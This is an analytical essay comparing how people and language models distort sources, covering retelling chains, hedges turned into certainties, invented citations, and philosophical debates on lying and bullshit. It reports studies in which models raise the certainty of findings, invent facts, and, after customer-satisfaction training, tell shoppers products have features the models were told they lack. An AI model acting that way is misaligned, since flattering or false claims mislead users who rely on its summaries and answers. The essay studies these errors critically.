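Bartlett also had people pass a story along, each retelling the previous person's version. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) credits him with introducing this method, which researchers call a transmission chain. Researchers can use it to compare people and models fairly directly, because both can start from the same text.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023), in *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, took stories from five earlier experiments with people and asked an early version of ChatGPT to shorten them. They then had it shorten its own summaries, usually for three steps. Like people, ChatGPT kept more of the details that were negative, threatening, social or in line with gender stereotypes. It also tended to interpret ambiguous details negatively. In one story, for example, a man takes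 an old woman's bag, which could mean he is helping her or robbing her.

In other ways, ChatGPT's retellings differed from people's. People had kept gossip and other social information equally well, while ChatGPT favoured gossip. People's first retellings had favoured details that broke a stereotype, and only later ones favoured details that fitted it. ChatGPT favoured the fitting details from the start. Acerbi and Stubbersfield attribute the model's preferences to its training text, which is full of the things people like to pass on. People and models can therefore produce similar retellings through different processes. ChatGPT also had each text in its prompt, while people in such experiments usually work from memory.

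People seem to retell stories more freely than language models do. Breithaupt, Otenen and colleagues (2024) compared people with ChatGPT directly in *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*. According to *Redefining Cognitive Domains in the Era of ChatGPT*, people introduced 55–60% new words and concepts at each retelling. This figure is not an error rate, since a good paraphrase contains many new words.

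People also add unsupported material when they have a source in view. Sui and colleagues studied conversations in which one person answered another with the help of Wikipedia passages. Graders found that 87% of 21,445 such answers contained something the passage did not support. The writers were making conversation rather than reporting a source, so we can learn little from this figure about their accuracy when it matters. The unsupported answers read more like stories, scoring 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.52 for the supported ones. Sui and colleagues conclude that models share a human habit of making sense of things through narrative. Their evidence from ChatGPT alone is weaker, because its inventions scored 0.66 against 0.64 for true answers, and researchers had asked it to produce the inventions.

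Later studies used longer chains made up only of language models. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) found that a text's tone, difficulty and length drift towards values that depend partly on the model. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), small models translated texts into another language and back 100 times. One text originally reported that a lorry driver had been fined because slabs fell from his vehicle and wrecked a passing car. After ten rounds through Thai, a bus had been fined instead. After 100, a small car had received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock and an explosion. On news articles, the same model lost facts more than four times as fast through Thai as through French. Lower temperatures and tighter instructions reduced the distortion.

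More capable models mostly lose information instead of scrambling it. In *Systematic Evaluation of the Quality of Synthetic Clinical Notes Rephrased by LLMs* (2026), five rounds of rephrasing left medical notes just as useful for predicting whether a patient would return to hospital, but less and less useful for assigning detailed diagnostic codes. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed an invented news article about library repairs through 100 copies of Gemini 3.0 Flash, each told to share the important parts with the next. Across 100 such chains, an average of about nine of the 26 tracked details survived. The name of the city always did, but hedges, such as a warning that the budget was "likely to increase", had a half-life of one step. Some loss was to be expected because the instruction asked for only the important parts, but it didn't specify which details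 to drop.

Ghafouri and Ferrara also wrote ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, from very tentative to absurdly certain. The versions started between 2.4 and 7.2 on a 0-to-10 scale of certainty, and after 100 steps all of them were close to 4.4. They contrast this with human retelling, which tends to remove doubt. They also suggest that the model penalises overclaiming more than hedging, because the most confident texts moved further. However, those texts started further from 4.4, which explains most of the difference. No people retold these texts, so the contrast with human chains rests on older research.

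People who read texts from the end of such chains rated them as more credible and polished than the originals but remembered fewer of the facts.

### When "may" becomes "is"

Losing a hedge can matter more than losing a fact. *Same Change, Different Meaning* (2026) gives the example of an AI editor that changes "roughly 1.5 percent" water to "exactly 1.5 percent". If the true value is 1.49 percent, the edit has made a correct statement false.

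Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured how often this happens. They gave five models 397 single-sentence scientific findings and asked them to paraphrase each one or rewrite it as *The New York Times* might report it. Another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judged which version expressed more certainty. People agree only weakly on such questions, but the model's judgments were closer to the average human view than a typical individual's were.

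The level of certainty changed in 38% to 64% of the paraphrases and 44% to 75% of the news versions, depending on the model, compared with 24% of the news articles that people had written about the same findings. Belem and colleagues warn that this isn't a controlled comparison. The journalists had other information and aims, and hadn't been asked to restate one sentence.

Most of the models raised the certainty of a finding between one and a half and two times as often as they lowered it. GPT-5.4 nano and Llama 3.3 did both about equally. Larger models also made changes, in 56% of the news versions by Claude Opus 4.7 and 46% of those by GPT-5.4. The researchers found no meaningful link between whether a model already treated a claim as true and whether it strengthened that claim. The tendency may come from journalism or from training that rewards decisive answers.

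Belem and colleagues also had models paraphrase their own output five times. With scientific findings, nearly all the change came in the first round. With sentences from radiology reports, the changes accumulated. Claude Haiku 4.5 had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one round and 40% after five. This is consistent with the convergence on moderate certainty that Ghafouri and Ferrara found, because radiologists hedge heavily and a move towards the middle would make their sentences more certain.

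### People and models compared

The table sets the human evidence beside the nearest evidence on models.

| | People | Models | Like-for-like data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited source does not support the claim | 17% of quotations in medical texts, 8% seriously | 30% (Claude Opus 4.5) and 53% (GPT-5.2) of claims about research, with web search | No |
| Certainty changed in a news version | 24% | 44–75% | Partly: same findings, different task |
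| Cues of doubt | Sounded equally sure of real and swapped choices; Dean admitted doubt when pressed | Expressed doubt or gave an alternative on 7–39% of failed tasks, depending on the developer | No |
| Asked for accuracy | Almost half of the errors in recalling a story disappeared | Changes of certainty in news versions fell from 64% to 42%; overgeneralisation rose in most models tested | No |
| Correction afterwards | Newspapers corrected under 2% of stories with factual errors | 3–20% of false references returned later in the conversation | No |

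The citation figures are the most comparable, and they appear to favour people. But Fan and colleagues chose little-known papers to make their test hard, while medical authors write about their own field and have reviewers. About 11% of claims in Google's AI Overviews were unsupported, which is within the human range, but the test was more lenient. The blind ratings by Liu and colleagues, which modestly favoured people, are better evidence than any of these comparisons.

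People and models are more alike in the types of error they make than in how often they make them. Both drop hedges, turn correlations into causes and credit real statements to the wrong source. It is harder to compare how often they cite works that do not exist. Baethge and Jergas excluded mistakes in the reference itself, so their figures don't measure how often people invented references before chatbots. As far as the older human studies can show, only models seem to turn very confident claims into moderately confident ones over many retellings.

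Asking for accuracy helps only in some cases. The reduction from 64% to 42% came from adding three instructions, the last of which told the models to preserve the original certainty. With all three, the models raised and lowered certainty about equally often, but still changed it in about 40% of cases. Setting the temperature to zero made the results worse, whereas Peters and Chin-Yee found that it reduced overgeneralisation. The human figure comes from people recalling a story they could no longer see. None of these studies tested people and models on the same text with the same request for accuracy.

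People are bad at correcting errors that others point out. In 2007 Maier followed up 1,220 newspaper stories with factual errors and found corrections for fewer than 2%. Criticism may do more to improve future work. In the six months after Sumner and colleagues published their study, 13% of press releases about correlational research made exaggerated causal claims, down from 28% in the same months a year earlier. Bratton and colleagues point out that this evidence is only correlational, and that the earlier year, 2014, may have been unusually bad.

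A press officer who accepts such criticism can apply it to the next release. A user who corrects a chatbot changes the text of that conversation but not the model's parameters, so the next user may get the same error. Developers can change the model's behaviour for everyone at once by retraining it, but that doesn't correct people who have already read and believed the false statement.

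## Whether a model's distortion is a mistake, a lie, indifference to truth or something like art

People and language models make many of the same errors, but the same false sentence can be an honest mistake, a lie, a bluff or a line in a novel. The difference depends on what the speaker believes and intends, and on what the audience takes the sentence to be.

Whether a distortion is a lie or comes from indifference to truth affects how much a listener can learn from it. Landes (2025), in *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, imagines a friend who always claims to have slept less than he did. If he says three hours, anyone who knows his habit can infer that he slept longer. If instead he has no idea how long he slept and picks a number because it sounds low, nobody can infer anything about how long he slept. Landes thinks language models resemble the friend who picks a number, because they produce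 false statements as confidently as true ones.

### Mistakes, lies and playing a part

Philosophers usually define a lie as a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes so that someone else will believe it. Someone who makes an honest mistake believes the false statement. Lying and being honestly mistaken both require beliefs, and philosophers disagree about whether a language model has any.

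*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) argues that a chatbot has no beliefs or intentions of its own but can play a character who has them, so words like "mistake" and "lie" can describe the character. Suppose a model's training text ends before December 2022, when Argentina won the men's football World Cup. Asked for the current champions, it names France, who won in 2018. The model is playing a well-informed person from before the final, who would be honestly mistaken. A model can also play a deceiver, or simply make something up.

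Shanahan and colleagues propose to tell these cases apart by generating the answer again. If the model is making something up, the answers will vary widely. A chatbot that has agreed to think of an object for twenty questions may name a different one each time the user asks for the answer, because it never chose one. If the model has stored a falsehood, the answers will agree. A deceiver's answers may agree too, but they change with the listener. For example, a model playing a crooked car dealer would lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age, so a tester who posed as both buyers would catch it.

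By this test, DeepSeek-V3 made up the three birthdays it gave for Adam Kalai, while a model that consistently gives Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace is making the equivalent of an honest mistake. The test works less well when a model misreports a source. Llama 3.3 generalised medical abstracts so consistently that it would probably generalise any one of them again on a second attempt. Such consistency would suggest a stored falsehood, but the correct wording was in the prompt, and a stylistic habit explains the result at least as well as a false belief about a drug.

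Shanahan and colleagues wrote about models that had only been pretrained, and say it is unclear how far the idea of role-play still applies after further training. They also warn against treating role-play as an excuse. If a chatbot tricks a user into sending real money, the user has still lost the money even if the chatbot was only playing a part.

Role-play also makes it harder to tell when a model is lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that a model told to play a dishonest character may not intend to deceive anyone, just as actors and novelists say false things to audiences who know they are hearing fiction. When several models were asked to rate the believability of scenarios in MASK, a dataset used to test for deception, the larger, newer models rated most of them unconvincing. False statements made in such scenarios are therefore weak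 evidence that a model would lie to a real user. But role-play excuses a false statement only if the audience knows about it, and a person who asks for a summary of a paper has no reason to think the model is playing a role.

### Speaking without regard for the truth

In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt discusses a remark that Fania Pascal made to Ludwig Wittgenstein when she was ill. She said she felt like a dog that had been run over, and Wittgenstein replied in disgust that she didn't know how such a dog feels. Frankfurt reads this as an objection that she hadn't tried to get it right, which is a different fault from getting it wrong. He calls this indifference to truth the essence of bullshit. A liar has to think he knows the truth in order to lead people away from it, whereas a bullshitter may say something true without knowing it, and hides that he doesn't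 care whether it is.

In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater apply this account to chatbots. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A statement is bullshit if whoever or whatever produces it is indifferent to its truth.
2. If a chatbot has no intentions, it cannot intend to convey the truth.
3. If it does have intentions, they come from what its makers designed it to do, which is to produce convincing, humanlike text.
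4. Either way, it is indifferent to truth, and its output is bullshit even when it is accurate.

They call this "soft" bullshit. "Hard" bullshit also requires an intention to mislead the audience about the speaker's agenda. They argue more tentatively that ChatGPT produces hard bullshit too, since its function is to seem like a normal conversational partner.

Fisher (2024) objects that a chatbot without intentions may not be capable of indifference to the truth. The wind in the trees can sound like "shhh", and stones on a beach can happen to spell "hi", but neither has said anything, so neither can be indifferent to the truth of what it says. If a model has no mental states, the same may be true of it. Fisher therefore proposes a definition of "mindless bullshitting" that doesn't mention attitudes. Under this definition, a system does it when it answers a factual question without having assessed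 whether the answer is true.

Fisher's example is a question to ChatGPT about the time John Major, the former British prime minister, fell into a pond, an event Fisher had never heard of. In October 2023 ChatGPT described it in detail, down to Major's good-natured smile as he climbed out. A month later it answered the same question by saying there was no record of the incident. The change was not reliable, since other users could still get the invented story, but it illustrates Fisher's point that a model can bullshit but doesn't have to. A system that checks its answers is no longer bullshitting, even if it checks them badly or against poor sources. But fetching a web page should not by itself count as checking, since Google's AI Overviews make some claims that the pages they cite don't support.

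The step about a chatbot with intentions is less convincing now than the others, because developers train models for more than producing convincing text. GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA, with and without the instruction to guess, suggest that only about 9% of the answers it withheld would have been right, compared with 43% of those it gave without being told to guess. Whether it answered therefore depended on something loosely related to the truth.

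In one of their arguments, Hicks, Humphries and Slater infer a chatbot's aims from the process that shaped it, which they compare to artificial selection. By the same reasoning, a model whose training rewarded right answers and admissions of ignorance has acquired something like an aim of getting things right, which counts against their conclusion.

The word "bullshit" loses most of its use if it covers a model that is accurate only because accuracy earns it high marks. A defender of the bullshit view could still apply the word, since Frankfurt's bullshitter also attends to the facts when they affect whether he can get away with what he says. But a proofreader who checks every page only because he could lose his job over mistakes still produces careful work, and his motive gives readers no reason to distrust it.

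In *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, Routledge (2025) argues that Frankfurt's bullshitter needs an ulterior motive. Someone rehearsing a play or singing a lyric is indifferent to the truth of the words without bullshitting, and Routledge thinks chatbots likewise have no motive that threatens the truth. He adds that a device can track something indirectly. A compass responds only to a magnetic field but still helps people find geographic north, and a model that has learned which word usually follows "Shakespeare wrote Romeo and" will complete a true sentence. The comparison helps explain why models are most reliable on facts that recur in their training text. It also suggests why their errors are hard to spot, since a compass near a piece of iron still gives a reading. In a longer journal article, *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (Routledge, 2025), he argues that earlier replies, including Fisher's,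 did not fully meet the argument on its own terms, and that the dispute depends on what gives a tool its function.

Routledge's point about motives is weaker when a company trains a model to please its customers, because that training can favour pleasing answers over true ones even if the model has no motive of its own.

### Measuring indifference

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure indifference to truth. They ask a model a multiple-choice question about a statement and treat the probability it gives to "true" as its belief. They then record whether the model claims the statement is true when it talks to a user. Their Bullshit Index is

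BI = 1 − |r|, where r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the statements it claims are true, and μ₀ is its average belief in those it claims are false. σ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, and q is the share of statements it claims are true. Because r is a correlation, it runs from −1 to 1.

Suppose a shop assistant puts the chance that each of four televisions has a certain feature at 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1. The index then depends on what the assistant tells a customer about them:

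| Does it have the feature? | r | Bullshit Index | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, no, no | 1 | 0 | Sincere |
| No, no, yes, yes | −1 | 0 | Systematic lying |
| Yes, no, yes, no | 0 | 1 | Indifferent |
| Yes, yes, yes, yes | Undefined | Undefined | Praises everything |

The index captures Frankfurt's idea that beliefs guide both liars and honest people, but not bullshitters. But it is undefined for a seller who says yes to everything, which is a very clear case of bullshit. It can also be misleading when the answers vary only a little.

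Liang and colleagues' main experiment simulated a shop where customers could see only the prices of three products and asked an assistant about a feature they wanted. The assistant had private information that said the cheapest product had the feature, said it did not, or left this open. The researchers compared small Llama models before and after training on ratings of immediate customer satisfaction. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature.

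| Information given to the assistant | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

When information was missing, the model admitted this 62.3% of the time before training but only 9.7% of the time afterwards. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. In one exchange, a customer wanted a television with an OLED screen. Before training, a Llama 2 model said that two of the sets had no screen type listed. After training, it said that those two could offer deeper blacks and more vibrant colours.

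The behaviour in the last row of the table is closer to lying than inventing a birthday is, because the model had just received the correct information. Training also increased positive claims most where the model's own estimate suggested they were false, so the model had not simply become confused about the products. But the trained model still made positive claims more often when they were true, which is the opposite of what a liar who wanted customers to be wrong would do. Its behaviour looks more like that of a seller who says whatever will please.

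These results count against the idea that all chatbots are indifferent to truth by design. The same model became far more indifferent through training, so the degree of indifference depends on what developers reward. The experiment doesn't show how much commercial training has this effect, because the researchers trained small models specifically for immediate customer satisfaction.

Liang and colleagues also report an index of 0.95 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.99 for GPT-4o on a separate set of sales and advice scenarios, but this is much weaker evidence. They calculated the index only from scenarios in which the prompt revealed a fault in the product, so an honest assistant would have made the same kind of disclosure every time. With so little variation in the right answer, a correlation near zero is hard to interpret.

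They also had a language model look for four rhetorical forms of bullshit: empty rhetoric, vague "weasel words", unverified claims, and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Customer-satisfaction training increased all four in the shop, and paltering became the most damaging to customers' choices. But people who judged a sample of the answers barely agreed on what counted (agreement scores of 0.03 to 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). One example of weasel words is "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases." This may well be evasive in a sales pitch, but the same hedges could be necessary for accuracy in a summary of a small trial.

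*Measuring Bullshit in the Language Games played by ChatGPT* (Trevisan, Giddens and colleagues, 2024) instead applies statistical analysis to the text itself. The hedge about the trial will be hard to classify with any measure based on wording alone, because whether it is evasive depends on the evidence behind it.

### The case from art

A more generous view is that models depart from fact in much the way artists do. One can put the argument like this:

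1. Novels, caricatures and retold stories depart from fact, and they can convey truths that a literal record would not.
2. Models' confabulations share some of the features that allow stories to do this.
3. So confabulations can have value too, and removing them all would cost something.

The first premise is hard to deny, since a novel about an invented family can teach its readers something about grief. For the second, Sui and colleagues rely on their finding that false answers are more story-like than true ones. They define confabulation as an impulse to make a coherent story out of the available information, even when there isn't enough of it. They also found that more story-like replies were more coherent, but the link was so weak that how story-like a reply is hardly helps predict its coherence.

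They did not test readers, and they acknowledge that experiments with people are needed to show whether anyone benefits from a story-like falsehood. But some of the research they cite suggests that stories often persuade people better than structured arguments do, so the same story-like quality that helps a novel can make a false summary more misleading.

Caricature is a poor comparison for a different reason. A caricaturist exaggerates what sets a face apart, whereas the errors described in earlier sections mostly make the source more typical. Examples include the famous paper credited to the wrong researcher and the cautious and confident texts that ended up equally certain. Models are more like Bartlett's participants, who remembered canoes as boats. The distinctive details that models tend to remove are often what a reader most needs from the source.

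Landes describes how a careless remark can lead someone to a truth. A bored visitor to an art gallery, trying to sound clever, says that the village behind Monet's haystacks depicts both stasis and change. His companion studies the painting and finds that he is right. She learns something from bullshit, but only because she looks for herself. People usually ask for a summary to avoid reading the original, so they skip the checking that made the remark useful.

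Philosophers have explained why novelists aren't liars, but their explanations don't extend to summaries. In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse* (1975), John Searle argued that anyone who makes an assertion is committed to its truth and must be ready to give evidence for it. A novelist only pretends to assert, under conventions that suspend these commitments, and doesn't intend to deceive. Frankfurt makes a similar point about the "bull session", in which friends try out opinions on religion, politics or sex. Everyone understands that the speakers may not mean what they say. Because they don't pretend otherwise, Frankfurt doesn't count their talk as bullshit.

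Kendall Walton's *Mimesis as Make-Believe* (1990) explains fiction by how it is used. A work of fiction is a prop in a game of make-believe, like a doll or a toy truck, and it directs its audience to imagine certain things. Walton thought cracks in a rock could be a story if they happened to spell one out, even though nobody wrote it.

The two theories differ on whether a model can write fiction. If fiction requires pretending, and pretending requires intentions, then a model without intentions cannot write a story, though its user can present the text as one. On Walton's account, the model's story is fiction as soon as people use it as fiction. But the claim that poetry boosts memory by 27% can't be excused as fiction under either theory, because Sam Illingworth had asked what his paper reported and was given no cue to imagine a finding.

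### Three writers who altered the record

In practice, fiction and reporting sometimes overlap, because some human writers have changed the facts in works that readers take as true.

Thucydides included many speeches in his history of the Peloponnesian War, and he explained near the beginning how he had composed them. Because he and his informants could not remember the exact words, he wrote what he thought each situation called for, while keeping as close as he could to the general sense of what the speaker had said. Scholars still argue about how much freedom this gave him, but readers who see his explanation know not to treat the speeches as transcripts. The explanation is less effective when a passage is quoted without it. People often quote the funeral speech he gives to Pericles as though the words were certainly Pericles' own.

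Many chatbots also carry a notice that they can make mistakes, but this is a much weaker disclosure than Thucydides gave. He identified the part of his work that he had composed and the rule he had followed. A general warning does neither, so a reader cannot use it to tell which parts of a summary come from the source and which the model added.

John D'Agata made no such disclosure in an essay about a teenager's suicide in Las Vegas, which *The Believer* published in 2010. *The Lifespan of a Fact* (2012), by D'Agata and his fact-checker, Jim Fingal, presents their arguments over the essay. D'Agata had changed the number of the city's strip clubs from 31 to 34 because he preferred the rhythm. He maintained that he was writing an essay rather than journalism and that an essayist owes readers something other than accurate figures. Fingal kept objecting that readers would take the figures as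 fact.

Fingal has the stronger argument on either theory of fiction, because D'Agata relied on a convention that many of his readers did not know about. The essay may be good art and still mislead people about Las Vegas. But D'Agata's defence is stronger than any available for a model's invented 27%, which has no identified artistic purpose. He knew the real number, chose to change it and could explain why.

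*Masson v. New Yorker Magazine*, a libel case the US Supreme Court decided in 1991, concerned altered quotations. The psychoanalyst Jeffrey Masson had sued over a profile in which Janet Malcolm quoted him as saying that senior colleagues saw him as an "intellectual gigolo". The phrase does not appear on her tapes. The Court ruled that deliberately changing someone's words counts as a knowing falsehood only if the change materially alters the meaning. It added that readers normally take quotation marks to mean they are getting a speaker's own words, but that a label such as "historical fiction" could change that expectation. A jury found for Malcolm in 1994.

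The ruling is useful for sorting the altered quotations in the broadcasters' audit. Perplexity's rewording of the trade unionist's remark about pay kept roughly the same meaning, while its version of the European Parliament's statement on membership criteria materially changed the meaning. However, libel law sets a lower standard than faithfulness because it determines whether a writer is liable for damaging someone's reputation. The reworded remark about pay would still mislead a reader who wanted to quote the trade unionist.

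### A story and a summary from the same model

Suppose one user asks a model for a short story about a poet who discovers that poetry boosts memory by 27%, and another gives it Illingworth's paper and asks for a summary. The same sentence about the 27% boost could appear in both outputs, and it would be harmless in the story but false in the summary. This illustrates Searle's view that nothing in the wording of a text makes it fiction. Fisher distinguishes the two by what the user requested. An answer to a factual question can be assessed as true or false, but fiction the user asked for cannot.

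It can be hard to tell whether a user wants fact or fiction. "Could you describe the time when John Major fell in a pond?" looks like a factual question, but a comedy writer might use the same words to ask for a scene. The sensible response would be to say that no such event is on record and offer to make one up. Readers can also mistake fiction for fact when a user forwards a model's story without the prompt. Gemini made a similar mistake when it reported a Radio France joke as news.

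A model writes fiction and summaries by the same process, one token at a time, and only the prompt sets them apart. Those who compare confabulation to art are right that the training that lets a model write a convincing scene also lets it write a convincing false result. That doesn't mean we have to tolerate the false results to keep the stories, because models already respond to the standard that a prompt sets. In Jeripity Venkata's tests, models told to use only the supplied document nearly always did so, even when it was wrong. They respond less reliably when the errors are subtler. Asking for no inaccuracies made most of the models Peters and Chin-Yee tested generalise more. To summarise faithfully, a model has to respond dependably to such requests, and it could do that and still be inventive when someone asks for fiction.

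### Four proposed differences from human error

If a model's false summary is not art, it might be an ordinary error of the kind people make, but it might differ from those errors in four ways.

**Intention.** A person who misreports a paper was usually trying to report it accurately, whereas a model may not be trying to do anything. That would distinguish the model from a liar, but people who make honest mistakes don't intend to deceive either. The best objection to relying on intention is that people judge institutions without it. A newspaper has no mind, and a headline, a cut paragraph and a photograph can together create a false impression that none of the staff intended. People still judge whether the newspaper reported the matter fairly, and they can judge a model's summary the same way. A model may still lack an honest author's intention to be accurate. Training can give it a tendency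 that has some of the same effects, but different training can remove that tendency, as the simulated shop showed. People also vary in how much care they take, though few stop caring so completely when the way others rate them changes.

Kalai and colleagues point out that people learn from embarrassment not to make things up. The lawyers who relied on court decisions invented by ChatGPT paid a fine, but the model faced no penalty. Reputation is only a limited restraint on people, though. Newspapers seldom correct their factual errors, and the author of an unsigned press release risks little personally. Companies that develop models also have reputations to protect, and they advertise low hallucination rates. But their concern for reputation changes a model only when they notice a fault and decide to train against it. The pressure to do so is strongest for errors that show up in published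 tests, which seldom check whether a summary overstates a conclusion.

In conversation, a colleague who is unsure may hesitate or offer to check, while a model's invented sentence usually reads like its accurate ones. This difference mostly disappears in print. Medical papers whose citations did not support their claims gave readers no warning. People who defended a choice of photograph they had never made also sounded entirely sincere. Models do express doubt on some of the tasks they fail, though how often they do so varies widely between developers. Fluency is a better basis for contrasting models with people. Writing like a specialist used to take some knowledge of the subject, so readers could treat the style as modest evidence of competence. A model can write in that style about things it has never learned. Confident impostors could always do this too, but it took them more effort.

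One person's misreading of a paper reaches that person's readers, while a popular model can give the same wrong answer to anyone who asks. Books and news agencies have long spread errors widely too, and so have press offices, whose exaggerated claims often reappeared in the news stories that Sumner and colleagues examined. But a model doesn't always repeat itself. Invented answers, such as the birthdays, can differ from one user to the next, which may make them harder to correct. When a newspaper prints an error, all of its readers see the same text, and any of them can report it. An error in a private conversation may have only one reader, who asked because they did not know the answer.

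None of these four features separates models from human writers in general, so none is a difference in kind. They could still matter in combination, because a single chatbot answer can have all four. The nearest human equivalent is an exaggerated press release. Its claims are unhedged, it may not name an author, dozens of newsrooms may copy it, and it can mislead without anyone having meant it to. A suspicious journalist can call the press office and ask for the researcher who did the work. A chatbot user can ask for the sentence in the paper that supports the claim, but then has to open the paper to check that it is there.
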